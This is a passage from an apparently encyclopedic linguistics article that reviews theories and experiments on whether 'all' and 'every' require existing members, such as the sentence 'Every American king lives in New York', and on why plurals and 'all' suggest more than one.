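Reinhart later argued that speakers do presuppose that there are kings, but that this presupposition doesn't come from the meaning of "every". If it did, it should appear whenever someone uses the word, but it seems to be absent from the nurse's report. It seems to depend on what the sentence is about and what the speaker is emphasising. Von Fintel quotes her description of these presuppositions as "only a (pale) reflection" of the way people interpret topic and focus. In 2007, Bart Geurts also kept the textbook truth conditions and treated the presupposition as separate.

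It may be impossible to observe any difference between this account and Strawson's. On both, people find the sentence odd because they are expected to take the existence of kings for granted. The accounts disagree only about a truth value that people don't report. However, the professor's silent classes may offer a test. On the textbook reading, a professor with no questions to answer has responded to every question, so the silent classes can't make the sentence false. Strawson's defenders have to say that listeners leave those classes out. Both explanations work, though the textbook one needs no extra step for this example. For the ten professors under "no", however, the textbook reading needs listeners to leave out a silent class.

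Abusch and Rooth, and also Peters and Westerståhl, proposed an implicature instead, applying Grice's maxims as in the case of the hatless speaker. A speaker who chooses the test sentence over the stronger "There are no American kings" suggests that she doesn't believe the stronger one. Unlike in the hatless case, the listener already knows there are no kings, so the suggestion is absurd, and people find the sentence odd even though it is true.

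The same reasoning applies to "No American king lives in New York", which also follows from "There are no American kings". So "no" should sound as odd as "every". But Lappin and Reinhart had reported that while most people found "every" odd with an empty restrictor, many would call the "no" sentence true. Abusch and Rooth answered that a charitable listener can take the speaker to be thinking only about New York. Someone who has checked the city's residents can report that no American king lives there without considering whether there are any elsewhere, but she couldn't make a claim about every American king from the same evidence.

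Questions are harder for the implicature account to explain. Bott and colleagues also asked "Are some of the squares red?" about pictures in which all of them were. Participants answered "yes" 89% of the time, although they should often have objected if "some" had kept its usual suggestion of "not all". So a standard implicature mostly disappeared in a question, while the oddness of an empty restrictor did not. A follower of Grice might reply that "Is every square blue?" is a pointless question when there are no squares. That may be right, but then the oddness comes from the pointlessness and not from a comparison with a stronger statement. Von Fintel doubts the implicature account for a more general reason, which is that later research has found implicatures based on how much a speaker says to be far less common than linguists once thought.

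Lappin and Reinhart's own explanation was based on how people check sentences. To check "Every American king lives in New York", a listener has to start with the American kings and find out where each one lives. Searching New York is not enough, because a king in Boston would make the sentence false. Since there are no American kings, she can't begin, and she finds the sentence odd, although it is true. She can check "No American king lives in New York" by starting with either group, because it is equivalent to "No one who lives in New York is an American king". She can therefore start with the New Yorkers, find no king among them and answer "true". Listeners can swap the two groups in this way with "no", "some" and the number words, but not with "every" or "most".

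This explains why "every" should be odder than "no", but that difference may not exist. For years linguists relied on their own intuitions and informal checks in class. In Bott and colleagues' experiment, the rate of "odd question" answers did not differ reliably between "every", "no", "more than three" and "fewer than three". Lappin and Reinhart could reply that each picture had two groups of shapes, so participants had to locate the squares first, whichever word was in the question. Bott and colleagues themselves point out that this design encouraged people to treat all the quantifiers as strong. But the reply doesn't cover a survey that used sentences without pictures and also found no reliable difference in "can't say" answers.

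Maria Aloni, one of Bott's co-authors, has more recently suggested another mental habit, which she calls neglect-zero. People tend to ignore situations in which a sentence is true only because something is empty. This could in principle explain the American kings example, but the experiment suggests it doesn't. When there were squares but none was blue, about 37% of answers to "Are fewer than three squares blue?" were logically wrong, and people rarely called the question odd. When there were no squares at all, nearly everyone called it odd. Bott and colleagues conclude that neglect-zero explains the first result and presupposition the second. Their data favour presupposition over implicature quite strongly, but can't show whether the presupposition is part of the meaning of "every", as de Jong and Verkuyl held, or comes from the way people use it, as Reinhart did.

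### Trespassers and unicorns

Some sentences with "all" and "every" cause no difficulty when the restrictor is empty. Examples include the notice "All trespassers on this land will be prosecuted" and the sentence "Every unicorn has exactly one horn". Linguists call such sentences lawlike. They connect a kind of thing with a property or consequence, and inspecting existing examples doesn't settle whether they are true. By contrast, "Every American king lives in New York" is contingent and sounds like a report on particular people. Moravcsik thought that "all" reliably requires an instance only in factual reports.

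The notice about trespassers is acceptable even when there are none, but von Fintel shows that this is not good evidence for the textbook reading. That reading also makes "Every unicorn has exactly two horns" true, because there are no unicorns, yet people confidently call it false. They are evidently not judging the sentence by the actual number of unicorns.

He prefers an analysis by Angelika Kratzer, in which lawlike sentences contain a word like "will" or "would", spoken or not, that directs attention to possible situations. The notice then comes out as follows:

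- It asserts that in every relevant possible situation, all the trespassers in that situation are prosecuted there.
- It presupposes that each of those situations has trespassers in it.

So "all" keeps its presupposition, but the trespassers only have to exist in the situations the landowner is talking about. The same is true of sentences about unicorns. In the situations we imagine, unicorns have one horn each, so "exactly one horn" is true and "exactly two horns" is false. Newton's first law, which the textbook formula handled badly, fits this pattern too.

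Reinhart had three objections to Kratzer's analysis, and von Fintel answers each. The first relied on work on pronouns, which had shown that an operator outside a phrase like "every trespasser" normally can't control which individuals the phrase ranges over. Von Fintel replies that the hidden "would" controls only which situation the trespassers belong to. "Every student protested" needs such a situation anyway, since it is about actual students and not people who might have been students.

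She next objected that "All unicorns in the park tend to wake up early" still seems to require unicorns in the park, even though it is a general statement about habits. Von Fintel thinks that "tend to" applies only to the waking up, so the speaker first picks out the actual unicorns in the park and then describes their habits. The notice works differently because it concerns potential trespassers.

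Finally, Reinhart pointed out that "Every unicorn is a unicorn" seems true but contains no word like "would". Von Fintel replies that the word doesn't have to be spoken. Accepting the sentence is a judgment about logic, and such judgments can reasonably be taken to cover all possible cases. This is his weakest reply, because a theorist who can add a silent "would" wherever it helps can explain almost any judgment. The reply is more convincing when something else in the sentence supports the silent word. In "Any trespasser will be prosecuted", for example, "any" is used in a way that appears only in sentences about possibilities, and the sentence doesn't require an actual trespasser, as the analysis leads one to expect.

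The lawlike cases therefore don't decide between the five accounts. Anyone who believes that "all" asserts, presupposes or suggests an instance can add Kratzer's hidden word and say that the instance has to exist only in the imagined situations. A defender of the textbook truth conditions also needs the hidden word, to explain why it isn't acceptable to say that all unicorns have two horns.

### Whether "all" has two meanings

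De Jong and Verkuyl explained the notice about trespassers differently. As von Fintel describes their view, words like "all" are ambiguous, and the notice uses a marginal second meaning that lacks the presupposition. A word is ambiguous in the strict sense if speakers have to learn separate meanings for it, as they do for "bank". The alternative is that "all" has a single meaning and the context explains why the presupposition is missing from the notice.

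A common test is to look for a sentence that appears to contradict itself but has a sensible reading. Horn's *The Singular Square* gives the example "It's not likely that Federer will win and not likely that he won't". This can be true of an evenly matched game if "not likely" means only that the chances are no better than even. If it means "probably not", the sentence is a contradiction. "Unlikely" has only the second meaning, so "It's unlikely that Federer will win and unlikely that he won't" has no sensible reading.

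A landowner who had no trespassers last year would sound as if he were contradicting himself if he said "I fined all trespassers last year, but I didn't fine all trespassers". If "all" were ambiguous between the zero-or-more and one-or-more readings, he could mean the first "all" as zero-or-more and the second as one-or-more, and both halves would be true. With a little effort, people can usually make sense of "I went to the bank, but not to the bank", but the same effort doesn't help with the landowner's sentence.

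He could say "I didn't fine all the trespassers, because there weren't any". Speakers can reject almost any presupposition this way, as in the example of the missing knave, so the sentence need not be the denial of the one-or-more reading that it appears to be. Nobody concludes from the knave example that "the" has two meanings. The "the" in "all the trespassers" may also cause part of the effect.

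Another standard test for ambiguity uses a shortened second clause. "Ann went to the bank, and so did Ben" can't normally mean that Ann went to a river and Ben to a cash machine, because the missing words have to keep the meaning they had the first time. Suppose that Ann fined all six of her trespassers and Ben had none to fine. Whether people accept "Ann fined all trespassers last year, and so did Ben" wouldn't settle whether "all" has a second meaning. The zero-or-more reading is true of both Ann and Ben, so a person who accepts the sentence could be using that reading throughout. The test is useful only when neither meaning includes the other.

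A better argument against ambiguity is that other words behave the same way as "all". "Most trespassers will be prosecuted" works as well on a notice as the version with "all", and "Most American kings live in New York" is as odd as the test sentence. If the difference came from two meanings of "all", then "every" and "most" would each need two meanings that differed in the same way. So would the German word for "every", with which Bott and colleagues got their results. Unrelated meanings, like those of "bank", rarely match so closely across words and languages. It is simpler to suppose that each of these words has one meaning, and that a notice and a report differ in which situations they are about.

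## What people judge when there is nothing to count

The first published survey of sentences like "Every American king lives in New York" seems to be Mankowitz's *Experimenting with every American king* (2023). Mankowitz recruited English speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and showed them sentences with no picture or story. They could answer "True", "False" or "Can't say". The instructions suggested "Can't say" for "The square triangle has four sides". Participants had to answer correctly on at least three quarters of the easy control sentences, such as "No green stars are on the American flag".

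### Three surveys about American kings

The table gives the answers for the main types of sentence with an empty restrictor. It shows one of the eight versions of each type.

| Survey | Sentence | True | False | Can't say |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First (54 people) | Every American king lives in New York | 2.8% | 66.2% | 31.0% |
| First | No American king lives in New York | 55.6% | 16.2% | 28.2% |
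| Second (48 people) | Every American king lives in New York | 1.6% | 43.2% | 55.2% |
| Second | Not every American king lives in New York | 18.8% | 15.1% | 66.1% |
| Third (40 people) | The "every" sentence with "actual", "real-life" or similar added | 1.9% | 52.8% | 45.3% |

Hardly anyone gave the textbook answer, "True", to the "every" sentence. On the textbook truth conditions, people should answer "True", or "Can't say" if they are put off by how odd the sentence is. If "every" presupposes that there are kings, they should answer "Can't say". Only the Aristotelian account, on which the speaker asserts that there are kings, predicts "False", which made up two thirds of the answers in the first survey. But it doesn't predict the 31% who answered "Can't say", so its defenders have to explain why some people find the sentence odd.

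People answered "can't say" about as often for "no" as for "every", and the small difference was well within chance. So the survey doesn't support Lappin and Reinhart's claim that "every" sounds odder than "no" with an empty restrictor. People who gave a definite answer nearly always called the "every" sentence false and usually called the "no" sentence true. Lappin and Reinhart were right that many people accept the "no" sentence, but they thought the "every" sentence puzzled people, who in this survey more often called it false than answered "can't say".

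Mankowitz argues that people who find a sentence odd do not choose between "False" and "Can't say" more or less at random. If they did, the two answers should divide in the same proportion for "every" and "no". But "False" made up 68% of the answers other than "True" for "every", and only 36% for "no".

The same figures count against a neat model that one of the article's reviewers proposed. Suppose that "every" always presupposes kings, while "no" does so only some of the time. When the presupposition fails, people answer "Can't say" with a fixed probability q and "False" otherwise. When "no" carries no presupposition, they answer "True". The "every" sentences give a q of about 0.32. For "no", 44.4% of the answers were something other than "True", and the model predicts that these should divide as follows:

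- "Can't say": 0.32 × 44.4%, or about 14% of all answers (the survey found 28%)
- "False": 0.68 × 44.4%, or about 30% of all answers (the survey found 16%)

The prediction is nearly the opposite of the result. The model could still work if q were different for "no", but its defenders would then have to explain why it differs.

The second survey addressed Peters and Westerståhl's objection that the Aristotelian account makes "Not every American king lives in New York" true, against most people's intuitions. Few people answered "True", but slightly more answers were "True" than "False". That is awkward for the textbook account, on which the sentence is false and also wrongly suggests that some American kings live in New York. Since the restrictor is empty as well, the sentence should almost never get "True", yet nearly a fifth of the answers were "True".

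This only weakly supports the other accounts, since two thirds of the answers were "Can't say". The false suggestion may have kept some people from answering "True", but the survey can't show how many. The survey does weaken Peters and Westerståhl's objection, which depends on a clear and widely shared intuition that the "not every" sentence is untrue because no American king lives anywhere else.

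The second survey also shows that the balance between "False" and "Can't say" is unstable. The "every" sentences were the same as in the first survey, but "Can't say" rose from 31% to 55%. Mankowitz suspects that the surrounding sentences caused the change. "Not every" is harder to process than "no", and a run of hard sentences may leave people tired or confused. The firmest result is that "True" answers stayed below 3% in all three surveys, but this leaves open whether people think the sentence is false or just odd.

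### Why "Every American king is an American king" is different

In the second survey, most people did accept "Every American king is an American king". They answered "True" to this and similar sentences 67.7% of the time. Almost nobody accepted the version with "not every".

This supports the textbook account less than it first seems to. With no king, the sentence is true on the textbook account, false on the Aristotelian one and neither true nor false on the presuppositional one. Lappin and Reinhart had cited this sentence as one that any good theory should make true. But the textbook account makes it true because there are no American kings, and it makes the sentence about New York true for the same reason. People who accepted one for that reason should have accepted both.

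Mankowitz suspected that people were treating the sentence as lawlike, the way they treat "Every unicorn has exactly one horn", and designed the third survey to check. All 40 participants judged two groups of "every" sentences, all with empty restrictors. In the first group, words like "actual" or "real-life" tied the sentence to the real world. In the second, the predicate was part of the restrictor's meaning, as in "Every American king is royal". Participants answered "true" 1.9% of the time for the first group and 46.6% of the time for the second.

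None of the five accounts predicts this difference on its own. Kratzer's hidden "would" can explain it, because any American king we imagine will be royal but need not live in New York. Or people may accept some of these sentences from the words alone. "Every blue blicket is a blicket" sounds true even to people who don't know what a blicket is, and they don't have to imagine one. This can't explain all lawlike sentences, since "Every raven is black" is also lawlike and its truth doesn't follow from what "raven" means. Either way, the 67.7% isn't good evidence that people count "every" as true of an empty group.

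### Whether the other accounts can explain "False"

Mankowitz looks at three ways in which someone who rejects the Aristotelian account might explain the "False" answers.

People might imagine an America with kings and judge the sentence against that. Some of those kings would presumably live outside New York, so the sentence would be false. By the same reasoning, people should accept "Every American king lives on Earth". Adding "actual" or "real-life" should discourage such imagining, yet more than half the answers in the third survey were still "False". Mankowitz admits that this isn't conclusive, because nobody knows what the participants were imagining.

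It is harder to explain the "False" answers by the implicature that Abusch and Rooth proposed, that there may be American kings. People might find that suggestion absurd, but on Abusch and Rooth's account the "no" sentence carries it too, and people answered "False" to that sentence only a quarter as often.

The lawlike sentences are a problem for von Fintel's explanation that "New York" gives people somewhere to look for a king. "Is royal" gives them nowhere to look, yet about a quarter of the answers to these sentences were "False". Imagining an America with kings doesn't explain those answers either, since the imagined kings would be royal too. The Aristotelian account explains them fairly easily if these people took the sentences as reports about actual kings.

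Defenders of the textbook account have the most to explain. On their view, people reject "every" sentences that are true, and some people accept "not every" sentences that are false. If people imagine kings where there are none, that might explain both results. But then their answers would not reliably reflect whether the sentences are true, and Mankowitz points out that surveys of this kind could no longer test the account.

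Her results don't establish the Aristotelian account either. Its defenders still have to explain the "Can't say" answers, and the version she finds most plausible borrows from its rival. On that version, people take the kings' existence for granted and find the sentence odd only when they understand it to be about American kings. Otherwise they call it false. She concedes that it would be hard to distinguish this version experimentally from a presuppositional account that includes von Fintel's explanation.

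A simple check would be to ask people why they answered "False". The answer "There are no American kings" would fit the Aristotelian account. "Even if there are some, none of them live in New York" would fit von Fintel's, and "If there were any, some would live elsewhere" would suggest that people were judging imagined kings.

The design has other limits. The sentences with empty restrictors used different words from those with non-empty ones, so something about kings or New York might have influenced the answers. "Can't say" is also ambiguous, since people might choose it because they don't know the facts. Some may have read even the "square triangle" in the instructions as a shape they had never learned about. Mankowitz suggests adding "There are some American kings" as a control, and leaving out anyone who fails to call it false. She also proposes showing pictures with sentences like "Every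 red circle is in the box", so that the experimenter can remove the red circles without changing the sentence.

### Pictures and an "odd question" button

Bott and colleagues did use pictures in their German experiments, but with questions instead of statements. They also replaced "Can't say" with "odd question", because they doubted that "Can't say" captures a feeling of oddness. Someone who knows that America is a republic doesn't lack information about its kings. If she finds a sentence about them odd, "Can't say" may seem wrong to her, and she may choose "False" as the closest way to object.

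A second experiment with the same 72 participants asked "Is every triangle either red or blue?" When there were no triangles, "odd question" was about as common as it had been for the missing squares:

| Answer | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Odd question | 632 | 89% |
| Yes | 56 | 8% |
| No | 22 | 3% |

The few people who did answer the question mostly said "yes", the textbook answer and the opposite of what Mankowitz found. These 78 answers are weak evidence, and some were probably slips, since participants answered correctly only 79% of the time when there were triangles and the correct answer was "no". Still, the result suggests that an empty restrictor is not enough by itself to make people choose "False", as they did in Mankowitz's surveys.

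The label on the button may explain much of the difference between 31% "Can't say" and 90% "odd question", but the experiments also differed in language, pictures and the use of questions. The German experiments also mixed in other questions with failed presuppositions, such as ones that used "both" for the wrong number of things. These may have taught participants to look out for odd questions.

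Thalmann (2025), in *Not so squeamish, Your Majesty*, ran experiments on singular phrases with "the", such as "the king", which normally require that there be a king, and only one. Participants again had three answers to choose from. When nothing fitted the noun, they treated the sentences like ordinary false ones. When more than one thing fitted, their answers resembled neither those for true sentences nor those for false ones.

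Many linguists regard "the" as the standard example of a word that presupposes existence. If they are right, people can answer "False" when a presupposition fails, and Mankowitz's "False" answers are less of a problem for the presuppositional account of "every". But Thalmann takes the results as a challenge to the usual theories of "the", because participants treated existence and uniqueness differently. Those theories say that a speaker either asserts both or presupposes both.

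### Reasoning about creatures that don't exist

Besides collecting truth judgments, an experimenter can test whether people think "all" requires at least one by asking whether "Some As are Bs" follows from "All As are Bs". People who reason as the textbooks do should hesitate when the As are fictional. In 2004 Paula Bucholc claimed that Polish speakers do hesitate, but gave no statistically significant result to support this. Spychalska (2009) tested the idea again in *Scalar Implicatures and Existential Import*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam.

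Spychalska needed words that clearly referred to nothing, which were surprisingly hard to find. She reports that first-year logic students agreed that there are at least seven gnomes in the world, apparently thinking of a famous Polish children's story. So she made up most of her creatures, such as "mermogliny" and "mroczniaki".

In one experiment, Polish students read single sentences and wrote down whatever they thought followed from them. A group of 24 read about real things, as in "All lawyers like cheese", and a group of 25 read mostly about invented creatures.

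| Step | Real things | Invented creatures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From "all" to "some" | 25% | 52% |
| From "no" to "some are not" | 8.3% | 28% |
| From "most" to "some" | 47.9% | 58% |

The students wrote down the inference from "all" to "some" about twice as often for invented creatures as for real things, the reverse of what Bucholc's claim predicts. Spychalska doesn't think the invented words caused the difference. The students who read about invented creatures were mainly philosophy students with some training in logic, while the others were studying library science. Real subjects also distracted people from the task. One participant, told that most philosophy students wear berets, concluded that some of them were imitating their lecturers.

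She concludes that people assume the creatures exist. That seems right for this task, because a student who reads "All mermogliny are pink" has no other information about mermogliny and can treat the sentence as the beginning of a story in which there are some. Someone who reads about American kings already knows that there aren't any. The two results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that people's willingness to suppose that the group has members matters more than whether it has any.

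In a later experiment Spychalska gave students the conclusion and asked whether they could say it on the basis of the premise. This time the sentences were all about invented things, so the results don't allow a comparison with real ones. The 48 students in one group accepted the step from "all" to "some" only 38.75% of the time. Their scores clustered at the extremes, with many students rejecting all ten examples and many others accepting all ten.

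The 38.75% does not by itself show that most people think "all" leaves open whether there are any. A second group of 49 students accepted the step from "most" to "some" only 56.3% of the time, although on practically any theory "Most mermogliny are pink" requires mermogliny to exist. Something other than doubt about their existence must have put people off, most likely that "some" suggests "not all". Spychalska's picture test supports this. When every dot in a picture was black, students wrote that all the dots were black and hardly ever added that some were, although they could see that there were dots.

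Doubt about existence, then, explains at most the gap of about 18 percentage points between "most" and "all". Spychalska thinks it doesn't explain even that. In her view, people infer "some" more easily from "most" than from "all" because "most" is closer to "some" in strength.

### When there are dots but none is blue

People also have trouble when the restrictor has members but none has the property. In *Empty-Set Effects in Quantifier Interpretation* (2018), Bott, Schlotterbeck and Klein asked 48 students in Tübingen to read German sentences such as "Fewer than five dots are blue" and then judge them against pictures of eleven dots. If no dot is blue, the sentence is true, because zero is fewer than five. The students wrongly rejected it 25% of the time. With one blue dot they made mistakes only about 5% of the time, and they answered nearly half a second faster. "More than five" and "exactly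 five" caused no such trouble when no dot was blue.

This could matter for "all", because on the textbook account "All my hats are green", said by someone with no hats, is also true only because something is absent. If people are generally bad at inferring from an absence that a sentence is true, that might explain why they reject "every" sentences when nothing fits the noun phrase after "every".

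An implicature might also explain the mistakes. A speaker who knew that no dots were blue would normally say so, so "fewer than five" might suggest "at least one". To test this, the experimenters looked at "More than five dots are blue" when all eleven were blue. Here too a speaker could have made a stronger statement with "all", but the students accepted the sentence 96% of the time.

Another of their experiments makes the implicature explanation even less likely. It used the sentence "None or three of the dots are blue", which explicitly allows for no blue dots. Participants still got it wrong about 30% of the time when none of the dots was blue. They made mistakes less than half as often when they judged "one or three" against the same picture. In a third experiment the sentences had two quantifiers, and the difficulties added up. For some sentences with "at most one", participants did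 no better than guessing.

Bott, Schlotterbeck and Klein think the trouble comes from how people check a sentence. To confirm that three dots are blue, a person only has to find the blue dots and count them. To confirm "fewer than five" when there are none, she has to conclude that the sentence is true after finding nothing. They cite research on rhesus monkeys that found that the brain represents an empty display differently from displays of one to four objects.

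The effect also appears in sentences with the German word for "besides", according to Bott and colleagues, who review those experiments in their later study. "Besides" lets the experimenter put a blue dot in the picture and exclude it from the count. This suggests that participants weren't just put off by reading "blue" and then seeing no blue in the picture.

The later study also compared these mistakes with an ordinary implicature. When all the squares were red, participants who answered "no" to "Are some of the squares red?" took almost 0.9 seconds longer than those who answered "yes". The mistakes about zero showed no such delay, so they probably don't come from the same kind of extra inference.

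A related effect appeared when people were asked "Is every triangle either red or blue?" and all the triangles were red. The correct answer is "yes", but of the 678 "yes" or "no" answers, 154 were "no". The people who answered "no" seem to have expected at least one triangle of each colour. Aloni's neglect-zero idea covers both cases, since in each the sentence is true even though part of it applies to nothing.

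Difficulty with zero probably isn't the main reason people reject "Every American king lives in New York". People made mistakes about blue dots in a quarter to a third of their answers, while at least 97% of the answers to the "every" sentence in Mankowitz's study were not "True". Response times also differed. In the German question experiments, people were slowest to judge "fewer than three" when none of the squares were blue, but they quickly dismissed questions about missing squares.

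The two cases also differ in if-clauses. A speaker can say "If fewer than three students came, the course would have been cancelled" without assuming that any students came, but a speaker who uses "all my hats" in an if-clause seems to assume that they have hats.

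## Why "all" suggests more than one, and often more than two

"All my hats are green" sounds odd from someone with one hat, and someone with two would more naturally say "both". This is partly because "hats" is plural, and partly because English has the phrases "my hat" and "both my hats", so listeners tend to infer that a speaker who uses neither has more than two hats.

### What the plural ending means

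"Emily fed giraffes" suggests that Emily fed more than one giraffe. Linguists call the step from a plural noun to "more than one" the multiplicity inference. Negative sentences are evidence that "more than one" is not simply what the plural ending means. If it were, "Emily didn't feed giraffes" should be true if she fed exactly one, but most people take it to mean that she fed none.

The inference also disappears in if-clauses and questions. Renans, Romoli and colleagues (2018), in *The abundance inference of pluralised mass nouns is an implicature*, give Greek examples that also work in English. If we agree to thank the tiger if she fed pigs, we should thank her even if she fed only one. Someone who knows that she fed only one would also answer "yes" to "Did the tiger feed pigs?" If we replace "pigs" with "more than one pig", a single pig is no longer enough in either case. Notices with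 "all" behave like the if-clause, so a notice that all trespassers will be fined applies even to a lone trespasser.

A speaker can still restore the inference by stressing the noun and adding a correction, as in "Emily didn't feed GIRAFFES, she fed only one!" So an explanation has to allow this reading and account for why it is unusual.

Renans, Sağ and colleagues (2020), in *Plurality and crosslinguistic variation*, describe three main accounts, all of which let "giraffes" apply to a single giraffe. If the only giraffes are Jill, Mary and Fran, the inclusive meaning of "giraffes" covers each giraffe alone, each of the three pairs, and the trio. The exclusive meaning covers only the pairs and the trio.

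On the ambiguity account, the plural can have an inclusive meaning ("one or more") or an exclusive one ("more than one"), and listeners prefer the one that makes the whole sentence stronger, unless it clashes with the context. They choose the exclusive meaning for "Emily fed giraffes" because feeding several giraffes entails feeding at least one. In "Emily didn't feed giraffes", the inclusive meaning is stronger, since feeding no giraffes entails not feeding several, so listeners choose that one instead.

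On the implicature account, the plural has only the inclusive meaning, and listeners work out the rest:

1. "Emily fed giraffes" literally means that she fed one or more.
2. The speaker could have said "Emily fed a giraffe". Literally this also means one or more, but listeners usually take it to mean exactly one.
3. "Exactly one" is more informative than "one or more", so a cooperative speaker who believed it would have used the singular.
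4. She used the plural, so Emily fed more than one.

Benjamin Spector's version of the account depends on the second step, because without it the singular and the plural would mean the same thing and the listener would learn nothing from the speaker's choice between them. The reasoning doesn't apply under "not". A cooperative speaker has no reason to prefer "Emily didn't feed exactly one giraffe" to "Emily didn't feed one or more", because the first is less informative.

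The third account, from Manuel Križ, relies on a property called homogeneity. "Emily fed giraffes" is true if she fed several, false if she fed none, and neither if she fed exactly one. Adding "not" swaps true and false, but the sentence is still neither if she fed exactly one. Speakers can use a sentence that is neither true nor false when, for their purposes, the actual situation is no different from one that would make it true.

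The accounts therefore disagree about what happens when Emily has fed exactly one giraffe.

| Account | "Emily fed giraffes" | "Emily didn't feed giraffes" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguity | false on the preferred meaning | false on the preferred meaning |
| Implicature | true but misleading | false |
| Homogeneity | neither true nor false | neither true nor false |

### What adults and children accept

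Young children usually draw fewer scalar implicatures than adults. If the multiplicity inference is an implicature, they should be more willing than adults to accept "Emily fed giraffes" when she fed only one. In 2005 Uli Sauerland and colleagues asked children aged three to five questions such as "Does a dog have tails?", and the children said "yes" more often than adults did. But the inference tends to disappear in questions, so questions are a poor way to test for it.

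In *Plurality inferences are scalar implicatures* (2014), Tieu, Bill and colleagues used statements instead. They showed short stories to 28 English-speaking children, aged about four to five and a half, and 43 adults. In one story, Emily visits a farm with many pigs and feeds only one. A puppet then answered a question about the story, and the participant judged whether the puppet was right. Some participants heard plural sentences and others singular ones.

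| Response to the plural sentence when Emily fed one pig | Adults | Children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected "Emily fed pigs" | 92% | 40% |
| Accepted "Emily didn't feed pigs" | 42% | 19% |

The children judged the singular sentences much as adults did, so they had evidently followed the stories. Their answers differed reliably from the adults' only for "Emily fed pigs", where the implicature account predicts a difference. The 42% is surprisingly high for a reading that is supposed to need special stress. Tieu and colleagues think these adults understood the sentence as "she didn't feed several, she fed only one".

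The same researchers reported three further experiments in *Testing theories of plural meanings* (2020). When a character had acted on only one thing, adults judged the positive and negative plural sentences differently. This fits the implicature account better than its rivals, which treat the two sentences alike. Children tended to reject the negative sentence but accept the positive one, just as they tended to accept sentences with misleading scalar implicatures.

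The Greek study found a similar pattern and extended it to nouns for substances. Greek speakers can say the equivalent of "Waters are dripping from the ceiling", which suggests a lot of water. This suggestion also disappears under "not", so "The zebra didn't drop sugars" means that it dropped no sugar at all. Children drew both inferences less often than adults did. This supports treating "more than one" and "a lot" as the same kind of implicature, since a plural ending on "water" can't mean "two or more".

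Turkish was a harder test, because some linguists had argued that its plural always means "more than one". If so, Turkish speakers should accept "Tiger didn't plant trees" when Tiger planted exactly one tree. Renans and colleagues tested 42 adults and 21 children aged four to six, who gave a puppet one, two or three strawberries for how well it answered. When Tiger had planted one tree, adults gave the sentence three strawberries 55% of the time. That is too low for a plural that always means "more than one", but well above the 2% in the Greek study.

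The researchers suspected that the wording of their question had affected the results. The experimenter had asked about "tree" in the singular, and the puppet had replied with "trees", which may have sounded like a deliberate contrast. In a second experiment with 38 adults, the experimenter asked only whether the puppet could say something about the story, and the sentences used fuller phrases like "tulips with blue petals". Acceptance fell to 33%. They also checked whether people took the sentence to mean that there were some tulips Chicken hadn't planted, and found no sign of this.

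So the Turkish plural seems to have an inclusive meaning after all, but the children's answers don't fit any of the three accounts well. They often accepted the positive sentence about one tree and mostly rejected the negative one, as English-speaking children do. But they also rejected "Lion carried some of the apples" about as often as adults when he had carried them all. If the multiplicity inference is an implicature like "not all", it is odd that they drew the "not all" inference but often failed to draw the multiplicity inference. The homogeneity account predicts that children will differ from adults on both plural sentences or on neither. The ambiguity account can say that children know only the inclusive meaning, but then it is hard to explain how they later learn the exclusive one, since every situation that fits "more than one" also fits "one or more".

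*The Plural is Unmarked* (2025) partly replicates the Turkish results with two other methods, and Rong's *Plurals under quantification* (2025) reports new experiments on plurals in sentences with universal quantifiers, so the choice between the accounts is still open. The evidence for an inclusive meaning is much stronger, and suggests that "hats" can literally apply to one hat, and so that "All my hats are green" can be true if I own just one.

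### Noses, legs and fingers

The plural ending can't be the whole explanation, because "every" takes a singular noun and is just as odd when there is only one thing to count. Jeretič, Bassi and colleagues, in *Core Concepts and Indirect Alternatives*, compare these sentences:

- "Billy broke all his noses" and "Billy broke every nose of his" are odd.
- "Billy broke all his legs" and "Billy broke every leg of his" are odd.
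- "Billy broke all his fingers" and "Billy broke every finger of his" are fine.

Linguists call the oddness of using "all" for exactly two things anti-duality. The plural ending can't explain it, since a plural like "legs" can refer to just two.

The usual explanation is a principle called Maximize Presupposition, which Irene Heim proposed in 1991 to explain the choice between "a" and "the". It tells speakers not to use a sentence S if there is an alternative sentence T such that:

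- T has a stronger presupposition than S, and
- in the context, S and T convey the same information.

If two sentences would give the listener the same information, a speaker should choose the one that presupposes more, provided that everyone already accepts what it presupposes. In an ordinary scalar implicature, by contrast, the speaker has avoided a more informative sentence.

Sauerland applied the principle to "all" and a single thing in 2008. For Billy's nose, the derivation goes like this:

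1. Everyone knows that Billy has exactly one nose.
2. "Billy broke his nose" presupposes that he has exactly one. "Billy broke all his noses" presupposes nothing so specific.
3. Since he has one nose, both sentences tell the listener that it is broken.
4. The speaker should therefore say "his nose".
5. If she says "all his noses" instead, she suggests that he doesn't have exactly one, which is absurd.

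Orin Percus (2006) and Sauerland explained the oddness of "all his legs" in the same way, with "both" as the alternative. "Billy broke both his legs" presupposes that he has exactly two legs, but otherwise conveys the same thing as "Billy broke all his legs". English has no word like "both" for exactly ten, so "all his fingers" has no such alternative.

The derivation doesn't depend on whether "all" presupposes that its restrictor has members. Even if it does, "at least one nose" is a weaker presupposition than "exactly one nose", so "his nose" is still preferred.

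Sauerland has also used the principle to explain the plural ending. Lyn Tieu describes his theory in Snippets' *Special issue in honor of Uli Sauerland* (2019). In his theory, the singular presupposes that there is exactly one thing and the plural presupposes nothing, so speakers have to use the singular whenever they can take "exactly one" for granted. If this is right, "my hats" sounds odd for one hat for the same reason that "all his noses" sounds odd.

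Tieu points out that how children learn singular and plural nouns poses a difficulty for Sauerland's theory. When researchers show children of 20 to 24 months a picture of one unfamiliar object and a picture of several, the children do better than chance when asked to look at "the blickets", but not when asked to look at "the blicket". On Sauerland's theory, "blickets" suggests several only because "blicket" presupposes one, so children who haven't learned the singular's presupposition should be guessing on both. One possible answer is that they do understand the singular but pick out a single object from either picture.

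### Why "not two" isn't part of the truth conditions

Jeretič and colleagues give three kinds of case where people don't find "all" wrong even though there are only two things. These cases suggest that "all" doesn't simply mean "all of at least three", because if it did, people should find it wrong whenever there are only two.

In one, the speaker doesn't know the number. A teacher who thinks her next class might have only two students can still say "Every student in my next class will have to work hard". If "every" required at least three students, she would be claiming without grounds that the class will have at least three. Maximize Presupposition correctly allows her sentence, because she can't use "both" unless she takes it for granted that there will be two.

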